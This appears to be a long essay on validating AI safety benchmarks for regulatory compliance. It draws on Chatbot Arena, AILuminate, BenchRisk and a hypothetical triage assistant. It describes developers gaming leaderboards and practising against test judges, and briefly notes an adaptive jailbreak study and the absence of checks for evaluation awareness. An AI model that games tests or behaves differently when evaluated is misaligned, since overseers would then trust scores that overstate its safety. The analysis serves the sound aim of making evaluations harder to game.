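Developers whose sales depend on a score will look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways won't improve the product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper analyses 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

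"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers privately tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of several scores will usually be too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

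Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model with different shares of data from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from the site, the version with no Arena data beat a reference model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. The score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to requests like those on the site.

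Arena's *Our response* disputes the size of the problem the paper describes. The claimed 100-point boost comes from a simulation that, according to Arena, uses an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper also gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. It adds that ArenaHard relies on an AI judge rather than users, that any provider may test privately, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

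The overlap doesn't answer the objection, because a provider that chooses its highest score is exploiting random error. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena is right that fresh votes remove this advantage, and it plans to mark some scores as provisional until it has collected 2,000 fresh votes. But fresh votes can't remove the advantage of having chosen or trained a version to suit the site's voters. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply ignored the unpublished scores, which he said would have shown how well providers were really doing. Like Arena, the research team has an interest in the outcome, because several of its members work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

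If a standard required every triage company to pass the same 500 cases, developers would study them closely and could find subtler ways to cheat than training on them. Such optimisation would make the test less valid, because scores would rise without a matching gain in safety. It would also be a harm caused by the policy, because engineers would spend their time on the tested emergencies instead of the ones patients have.

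### Unequal effects, false reassurance and cost

Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless requests that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile requests about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group. An overall score would not show any of these results. Some differences in refusal rates came from the test itself, because certain groups appeared more often in hostile requests. Correcting for this changed some rates by one or two percentage points.

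Unequal results are a validity fault if the test or its scoring causes them. Suppose the triage company's AI judge misreads "ring the out-of-hours doctor", which is urgent advice in Ireland, as advice to wait. The assistant would lose marks for using the local dialect, and the company might retrain it to use phrases that its patients find less familiar. If older people's results are worse because the assistant really does serve them worse, the score is accurate. Whether to release the product anyway is then a policy decision, unless the company has claimed that it works equally well for everyone.

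Passing the test can also cause harm by leading hospitals to reduce supervision. Suppose an old version of the assistant tells 5% of urgent patients to wait, but nurses catch 90% of these mistakes, so 100 of 20,000 urgent patients receive the bad advice. A new version makes this mistake with only 1.8% of urgent patients and passes the test, so the hospitals stop the nurses' checks. Now 360 patients receive the bad advice, although the assistant has improved. The measured failure rate is still valid, but the company's claim that hospitals can manage without a nurse is not. False reassurance is therefore a policy problem, and also a validity problem if the company's claim encouraged the hospitals to drop the checks.

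Providers may also question bad results more readily than good ones. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. The doubt is reasonable, but an assessor should check that the provider also applies it to reassuring results from the same test.

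Good tests can cost more than small companies can afford. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on each of 2,000 triage cases, the work takes 1,000 hours, or €100,000 at €100 an hour. A large supplier could easily pay that, but a start-up might not be able to. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, even though testing there costs much less. High cost is a policy problem rather than a validity fault, but it can reduce validity if small companies save money by using too few cases. A public body could keep a shared bank of secret cases and charge providers for each run, but it would have to replace the cases regularly as developers learned what they were like.

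### The claim that testing makes products safer

Regulators often justify compulsory tests by their benefits, and the Standards also require evidence of those benefits. Standard 1.5 would apply if a regulator promised that using triage scores to approve assistants would reduce deaths from delayed treatment. Standard 1.6 covers claims of indirect benefits, such as companies investing more in safety because they expect a test. Proof that the test accurately measures the failure rate does not support either claim.

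The Standards give the example of a school district that uses a test to decide which children are ready for kindergarten. The scores may correctly predict who will do well, but the children with low scores might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a triage test may correctly identify the weaker assistants, yet patients could be worse off without them if the only alternative is a telephone line that nobody answers.

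A regulator could introduce the requirement in some regions before others and compare the regions' missed emergencies and waiting times. It should also consider evidence against its claim, including Singh and colleagues' training experiment and the finding in "Safetywashing" that ordinary capability gains can look like progress on safety.

### Working through the triage test

Before release, the company should write down the effects it expects from using the test, with help from people who would notice them first, such as emergency nurses and family doctors. For each likely distortion, it should choose a second measure that would get worse if the distortion occurred, and set a limit for that measure in advance.

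| Predicted effect | Paired measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends people with minor complaints to hospital | Share of 500 minor complaints for which it advises same-day or emergency care | No more than 5 points above the share for telephone nurses |
| Developers tune the assistant to the test | Failure rate on new, hidden urgent cases | The same pass mark as the original test |
| Some patients get worse advice | Failure rates for children and for people with limited English | A separate limit for each group |
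| Hospitals stop checking the advice | Number of conversations that nurses review each month | At least 500 |

The minor complaints should include some that sound alarming, such as a heavy nosebleed that has already stopped. Doctors can write these by taking an urgent case and changing the fact that makes it urgent, much as Cui and colleagues rewrote harmful requests. At least two doctors should check each one, as with the urgent cases.

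The company should report the two error rates separately, unlike AOR-Bench, which combines both kinds of refusal error in one score. The hospitals can then see the choice they face. Suppose a silent trial shows that version 4 tells 3.4% of urgent patients to wait and sends 30% of the others to get care. Version 5's rates in the pilot were 2% and 50%. For 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 have urgent complaints, the results would be:

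| | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients told to wait | 680 | 400 |
| Other patients sent to get care | 24,000 | 40,000 |

Version 5 catches 280 more emergencies but makes 16,000 more unnecessary referrals, or about 57 for each extra emergency caught. That might be worthwhile if most of these people see a family doctor, but dangerous if they fill an emergency department that is already turning ambulances away. The hospitals and health authorities should make that judgement, because the test results alone can't settle it.

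The company also sets a date for review, perhaps three months after release, and names the person responsible. At the review, it compares emergency visits for minor complaints with those at similar hospitals that don't use the assistant, because something else, such as a flu outbreak, could also raise visits. If visits have risen and the assistant exceeds its limit for minor complaints, the company should make that limit part of the pass rule and retest the assistant. Visits might also rise while the assistant stays within the limit, for instance because the website attracts people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A new test wouldn't solve that, so the hospitals would have to add staff or change how they offer the service. The reviewer should also ask emergency staff what has changed, because the company probably hasn't predicted every effect.

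## Assembling the evidence and deciding whether it is enough

The triage company now has an evidence file for version 5 of its assistant. An evidence file is the set of documents that support using one test for one compliance decision. The assistant met the stricter pass mark, but all four of its failures involved head injuries. The pilot couldn't rule out a failure rate of 3.5% with real patients, and the assistant sent about half of the people without urgent complaints to get care. An assessor has to decide from the file whether hospitals can use the assistant without a nurse.

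### Why an average is the wrong summary

Under the Standards, strong evidence for one claim doesn't replace missing evidence for another. That rules out marking each kind of evidence and averaging the marks. Suppose an assessor gives the four links in the company's chain 9 out of 10 for scoring, 9 for generalisation, 2 for extrapolation and 8 for the decision. The average is 7, but the lowest mark is a better guide because there is hardly any reason to think the result holds for real patients.

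The Standards also allow the required evidence to rise with the stakes, and accept that people may have to work with less data when data are expensive. These two principles conflict in AI safety because the most serious harms are often the hardest to study. A sensible compromise is for a company with less data to make a narrower claim rather than meet a lower standard of proof. For example, a company that can't afford 2,000 cases can still sell its assistant for use with a nurse.

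Strictly speaking, validation never ends, but a judgement can stand until someone has a strong reason to question it. The file therefore needs a date and a list of events that would reopen the judgement.

### Who supplies the evidence and who checks it

The Standards make the test developer and the test user jointly responsible. The developer supplies evidence for the uses it recommends, and the user judges whether that evidence fits the setting. AI compliance usually involves three parties.

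The benchmark author should state what the score means and which uses it doesn't support, document how the items were created, and publish the scoring error rates. If a provider uses a research benchmark for compliance, the duty to justify that use passes to the provider.

The provider also writes the claim, tests the version it will sell, studies how the score relates to behaviour in use, and reports every run. When it builds its own test, as the triage company did, it takes on the test author's duties as well. The hospital has a smaller share of the duties, but it has some because only it knows whether its patients and staff resemble those in the pilot.

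The outside assessor should look for the weakest part of the evidence and try to refute it by reading the items, having independent experts rescore a sample of the replies, and running some new cases. An assessor who only checks that every document is present adds little.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Developers would build the case with one tool, a government body or accredited third party would check it with another, and a registry would keep each checked version. A registry would be useful for compliance tests too, because an assessor could see whether a provider had quietly dropped a claim between versions.

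### Test reviews with numerical bands

Psychologists already grade tests for buyers who can't evaluate the evidence themselves. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) publishes a review model, whose 2013 version asks reviewers to describe a test and then rate features such as its norms, reliability and validity. The Dutch committee on tests, COTAN, rates seven features, including the manual, the theory behind the test and its ability to predict a criterion. Both give reviewers numerical bands. These are the ones for reliability coefficients, with EFPA's figures for internal consistency:

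| Rating | EFPA | COTAN, important decisions about a person | COTAN, less important decisions about a person | COTAN, research on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Below 0.70 | Below 0.80 | Below 0.70 | Below 0.60 |
| Acceptable | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Good | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.90 or more | 0.80 or more | 0.70 or more |
| Excellent | 0.90 or more | Not used | Not used | Not used |

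COTAN also asks for at least 300 people in the norm group for important decisions, and 400 for a rating of "good". Under EFPA's model, a correlation of 0.20 with a criterion is adequate and 0.50 is excellent.

Barrett (2017), in *The EFPA Test-Review Model*, approves of the descriptive parts of the model but argues that its sections on reliability and validity rest on an untested assumption. Correlations and factor analysis treat a psychological attribute as a quantity, as if two extra IQ points meant the same amount of intelligence anywhere on the scale. Barrett sees no evidence that any psychological attribute has this property, and warns that psychologists may have to defend the assumption in court. A good statistical fit wouldn't justify it, because one common item response model also fits random coin tosses. Barrett's argument could still be sound even though Barrett works for an assessment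 company and wants a framework that would also suit newer commercial products.

The objection is strong against a "caution score" of 74 out of 100 but barely affects the triage claim, because eight missed emergencies are twice as many as four.

Few of the statistics used to validate tests of people apply to AI. Neither a reliability coefficient nor a correlation with a criterion shows whether a particular assistant is under a 2% limit, and nobody has 400 unrelated language models to form a norm group.

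COTAN organises its reviews in a more useful way. It rates each feature of a test separately and sets higher standards for tests used in important decisions. It also rates a whole feature insufficient if the answer to any one of certain key questions is bad, however good the other answers are.

### How regulators validate a toxicity test

Toxicologists have a problem closer to the triage company's. A regulator may have to use a test on artificial skin in a dish to decide whether a chemical irritates skin. In 2005, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published guidance on validating such methods. The developer explains what the method is for and how its result relates to the harm, then writes a protocol that others can follow. Several laboratories test the same chemicals under code numbers, without knowing which are irritants. Independent reviewers then examine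 the data.

Later methods of the same type can go through a shorter validation process. A new skin irritation test has to classify 20 reference chemicals with at least 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Repeated runs in one laboratory must agree at least 90% of the time, and different laboratories at least 80%.

The blind trial would transfer well to AI behavioural tests. The triage company could make ten versions of its assistant, weaken some of them in known ways, and send them all to three laboratories under code numbers. If the laboratories disagreed about which versions passed, or missed the weakened ones, the test would not be ready for use in compliance.

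The percentages would not transfer to AI tests. A test with 80% sensitivity would pass one in five unsafe assistants, which is too many if nothing else protects the patients. The percentages would be even less suitable as a standard for an AI judge, because at a 1% failure rate about 97% of the judge's flags would be wrong. Chemicals also stay the same for decades, so a validation that takes years can still be useful when it is finished.

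### The Validity Case

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a document called a Validity Case for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. They base the duty to produce one partly on *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that if privacy protects a person's dignity, the law should also cover what an institution infers from that person's data.

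The institution has to state its claim, show that its data support its interpretation of them, examine what could undermine the inference, and explain why the evidence applies to these people in this setting. It also names who must answer a challenge and who can suspend the system. Providers supply evidence of what the system can do, deployers justify using it locally, and an assessor examines whether the evidence and the justification fit together. Like the Standards, Mukundan and colleagues do not let averaging hide a serious weakness.

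In their main example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts that they will leave within a year, and managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence. The model predicts well for people the employer has already hired. The assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because people also leave bad workplaces. The assessor would also not allow automatic rejection until there was evidence about all applicants and about the effects of the policy.

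The proposal is most useful where it specifies what happens after the assessment. An assessor can reach four findings, which would apply to the triage company like this:

1. The claim has no defensible meaning. The company would have to define or drop "cautious" if it can't say what behaviour the word predicts.
2. The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient. The company couldn't offer the assistant in Polish before testing it in Polish.
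3. The evidence supports a limited use. Hospitals could use the assistant for adults while a nurse checks every reply.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim. If realistic messages produced a 4.8% failure rate, the company would have to suspend use without a nurse and follow up patients who had already received bad advice.

Mukundan and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, because the evidence needed depends on the claim and the harm. That is reasonable, but it means two assessors could reach different findings from the same file. Nobody has yet tested whether they would, and Mukundan and colleagues list this among the questions a trial of the method should answer.

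### A proposal for graded minimums

None of these schemes specifies how much evidence an AI test needs for a given decision. The next two tables do, but they are an original proposal that no standards body has adopted. "Supporting evidence" means the assessor also relies on something else, such as a nurse's checks or a limit on use.

| Evidence | Minimum for internal use | Minimum as supporting evidence | Minimum to decide compliance alone |
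|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A sentence on what the score covers | Version, users, setting and limit in writing | The same, fixed before the run and lodged with the assessor |
| Content | A map of the hazard with its gaps marked | Two experts check every item independently | Enough items in every cell that the claim covers, and outside experts review the map |
| Response processes | A search for leaked items | Fresh, unpublished items | Fresh items and realistic matched items, both within the limit |
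| Scoring | Somebody reads a sample of the replies | The judge's sensitivity and specificity on a new labelled sample | Experts also check every flag and a random sample of the rest |
| Error and pass mark | The number of items and runs | A 95% interval that allows for related items | The upper 95% bound is below the limit, with every attempt reported |
| Internal structure | Results by category | Intervals for each category | A separate limit for every group that the claim names |
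| Relation to use | None | A trial of a similar version | A trial of this version, with its upper bound below the limit |
| Consequences | A list of likely distortions | One paired measure, such as refusals of harmless requests | Limits for the paired measures, a review date and a named person |

A test qualifies for a column only if it meets the requirement in every row. The second table lists the result that counts as a failure for each kind of evidence, and what the provider must do after a change.

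| Evidence | It fails if | New model version | New AI judge | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No result could refute it | Rewrite | Keep | Rewrite |
| Content | A cell that the claim covers is empty | Keep | Keep | Redo |
| Response processes | Fresh or realistic items push the rate over the limit | Repeat | Rescore | Repeat |
| Scoring | Plausible scoring errors would change the verdict | Label a new sample | Redo | Label a new sample |
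| Error and pass mark | The upper bound reaches the limit | Repeat on fresh items | Rescore | Repeat |
| Internal structure | A named group exceeds its limit | Repeat | Rescore | Repeat |
| Relation to use | The rate in use could exceed the limit | Repeat, at least as a silent trial | Keep if people scored the trial | Redo |
| Consequences | A paired measure exceeds its limit | Repeat | Rescore | Redo |

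"Rescore" means running the new judge on the stored replies, which is quick. Even if nothing changes, the content evidence and the evidence from use should expire after a year, because the company's claim covers only a year.

By these minimums, version 5 can't go on the market without a nurse. Its four failures in 500 meet the minimum in the error row, but the pilot can't rule out a failure rate of 3.5% in use, and the company hasn't explained the missed head injuries. The file comes close to meeting the minimums in the middle column. If the company fills the empty cell for children with infections and finds out why head injuries were missed, the test could support a narrower claim, covering use where a nurse checks each reply and the company keeps collecting results. The company could apply again for use without a nurse once it has followed up more patients.

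The thresholds are open to dispute. Requiring a trial of the exact version may be too strict when a developer has changed only the layout of the website. The assessor should be able to waive that requirement, but only if the provider argues for the waiver in writing.

### An audit of AILuminate

MLCommons designed its AILuminate benchmark to grade products. Ghosh and colleagues want non-technical people to be able to use the overall grade when deciding whether to release or buy a system, which is close to a compliance decision. The benchmark's role may also grow, because in February 2026 MLCommons announced a Global Assurance Program built around it, with backers including Google and Microsoft (MLCommons, 2026).

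The table compares the v1.0 paper and MLCommons' later web pages with the kinds of evidence in the proposal.

| Evidence | What the documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and limits | Twelve hazards in single exchanges with a general chatbot, and a frank list of what the test leaves out | Shown |
| Intended use | Grades for release and purchase decisions, based on a list of hazards that the team did not develop for assessing the risk of actual harm | Partly shown |
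| Content | Written definitions and three prompt suppliers, but American norms and no public consultation | Partly shown |
| Exposure and coaching | Secret official prompts, and spare ones to detect overfitting, but no measurement of how much practice raises a score | Partly shown |
| Reasons for safe answers | No check on evaluation awareness | Missing |
| Human labels | Three raters per answer and a majority vote, but no figure for agreement | Partly shown |
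| AI judge | A chart of how its errors affect the grade, but no error rates in the text | Partly shown |
| Other errors | The choice of prompts and random variation in the answers, named but not measured | Partly shown |
| Grade boundaries | Clear rules, with no link to an acceptable amount of harm | Partly shown |
| Internal structure | One overall grade with equal numbers of prompts per hazard, and no check that the hazards belong together | Missing |
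| Relation to use | No comparison with conduct or harm after release | Missing |
| Consequences | A ban on tuning systems to refuse the tested topics, but no count of harmless requests refused | Partly shown |
| Expiry | Publishers must mark results from old versions as obsolete and present changed systems as untested | Shown |

MLCommons' rules on when a grade expires are better than most. A company that changes a tested chatbot's instructions may not advertise the old grade as applying to the new product. MLCommons can ban developers who break its rules.

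The AI judge is the most serious problem that MLCommons could fix quickly. Ghosh and colleagues say its errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They tuned it to miss few violations, so it raises many false alarms. Yet in a questionnaire at the end of the same paper, they affirm that its false-alarm rate is reliably low. These statements contradict each other, and publishing the rate would show which is right.

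Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms do little damage to most grades because the same judge also scores the reference system, but using the same judge only partly corrects for them. Shared false alarms move the ratio between a product's measured violation rate and the reference's closer to 1, so bad products look better than they are and good ones look worse. Suppose the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers, and the reference system's true violation rate is 2%. The reference's measured rate is then 4.9%. A product with a true rate of 6% has three times as many violations as the reference and should get a "Poor", but its measured rate is 8.8%, only 1.8 times the reference's, so it gets a "Fair". A product with a true rate of 1% drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

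The top grade has no such protection, because "Excellent" requires a measured rate of no more than 0.1%, or 12 answers in 12,000. The same judge would wrongly flag about 360 answers from a perfectly safe product, which would then miss the grade unless people overruled those flags.

Another weakness is that developers can practise for the test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the same private judge as the official one, and developers may keep using it until their model is ready. The official prompts are secret but come from the same pool as the practice prompts, so a high grade may reflect practice on very similar requests. The page also describes the public demo as a sample of the official test, whereas Ghosh and colleagues write that the public prompts come from the practice set. The page may just be loosely worded, but MLCommons should correct it,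 because it would matter if a tenth of the secret test were public.

The grade also doesn't cover determined attackers, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons now has a draft jailbreak benchmark, but the main test still uses single exchanges.

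AILuminate is good enough for internal use. It could be supporting evidence for a narrow claim about single harmful requests if MLCommons published the judge's error rates and somebody compared the grades with how models behave in use. A buyer would also need a paired measure of refusals, such as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A regulator should not decide compliance on an AILuminate grade alone.

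### What the reporting schemes check

BetterBench, which Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, rates benchmarks on 46 good practices in design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. It is written mainly for researchers, so it gives higher scores to benchmarks that make their data accessible.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the viewpoint of someone who has to make a decision. It presents BenchRisk, a scheme that lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures. Each problem starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, unlimited test runs have a severity of 0.8. Restricting them cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

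McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks and report each one's lowest mark next to its average, which is helpful because an average can hide a weakness. AILuminate came first with an average of 74 out of 100, and its lowest mark was 51, for comprehensiveness. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, averages 51 but gets only 4 for longevity, because developers can train on its published questions.

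The ranking warrants some caution. McGregor and colleagues disclose that several people worked on both BenchRisk and AILuminate. When five reviewers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. BenchRisk scores also rely on a benchmark author's own statement that a countermeasure is in place. AILuminate received points for restricting test runs, which is hard to reconcile with a practice test that uses the official judge.

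McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk and BetterBench scores. A benchmark can be well documented and still be a poor basis for a decision, so a provider can't rely on a good score from one in place of the other.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, applies to the published report of a test rather than to the benchmark. It focuses on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, developers should report how the test relates to the threat, how they scored the answers, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same task, and what they concluded. An assessor could use STREAM to find missing information, BetterBench to check how well the benchmark was built, and BenchRisk to look for ways its results could mislead. After using all three, the assessor still has to judge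 whether the evidence supports a particular legal claim, which is the purpose of a Validity Case or Kane's chain.

ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard now in development, may eventually cover part of this topic. According to MLCommons, it will address what makes a benchmark useful.

### Short model lifetimes

Developers object that a full validation takes longer than a model stays on the market. If the triage company spends a year on its file and its supplier replaces the underlying model every four months, the file will always describe a product that is no longer in use.

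The objection is right about some of the evidence. The map, the reviewed items, the scoring rules and the reasons for the 2% limit don't depend on the model, and producing them probably takes up most of the year. For a new version, the company has to run fresh cases, label a new sample of replies and repeat the paired measures. That might take three weeks if the doctors and software are ready. The company can run a silent trial at the same time on the websites that still use the old version.

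A small test could also help the company decide when to repeat the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But ten items are too few to show that a failure rate is below 2%.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the supplier of a rented model may update it without notice, so the company should ask for a fixed version in its contract. If the supplier refuses, the company shouldn't make a claim that covers a year.

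Some outcomes take months to appear, and a model that is six weeks old cannot have a year of patient data. In that case the provider should claim less, for instance by limiting the first release to a few hospitals with nurses. The provider does not gain any more right to make a claim because the product changes too fast for anyone to check it.

### Secret items

Publishing test items lets developers train on them, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Fields with longer experience handle this by controlling who sees what and when. Medical licensing boards keep live exam questions secret and have independent experts review them beforehand. In an OECD trial, the laboratories don't know which chemicals they are testing, but the reviewers see all the data afterwards. NIST now runs a programme in which developers can have models tested on hidden data in a closed environment,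 according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

The triage company could publish its map, its scoring rules, the experts' ratings and 50 sample cases. The assessor would read the other cases under a confidentiality agreement, bring in doctors who have no tie to the company, and publish the number of faulty cases they found. When the company retires a set of cases, it could publish them all so that anyone could check whether the earlier verdict was sound.

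Very little needs to stay secret permanently. MLCommons has a sound reason to keep its judge secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to filter out every answer that would count as a violation. The judge's error rates wouldn't help a developer do this, so MLCommons could publish them without weakening the test.

The public still has to trust whoever inspects the hidden items. That trust is harder to justify when employees of the tested companies help to run the test, as people from Google, Meta and other developers did for AILuminate. Their expertise improves the benchmark, but the person who inspects the hidden items and signs the report on them should not work for a company whose product is being tested.
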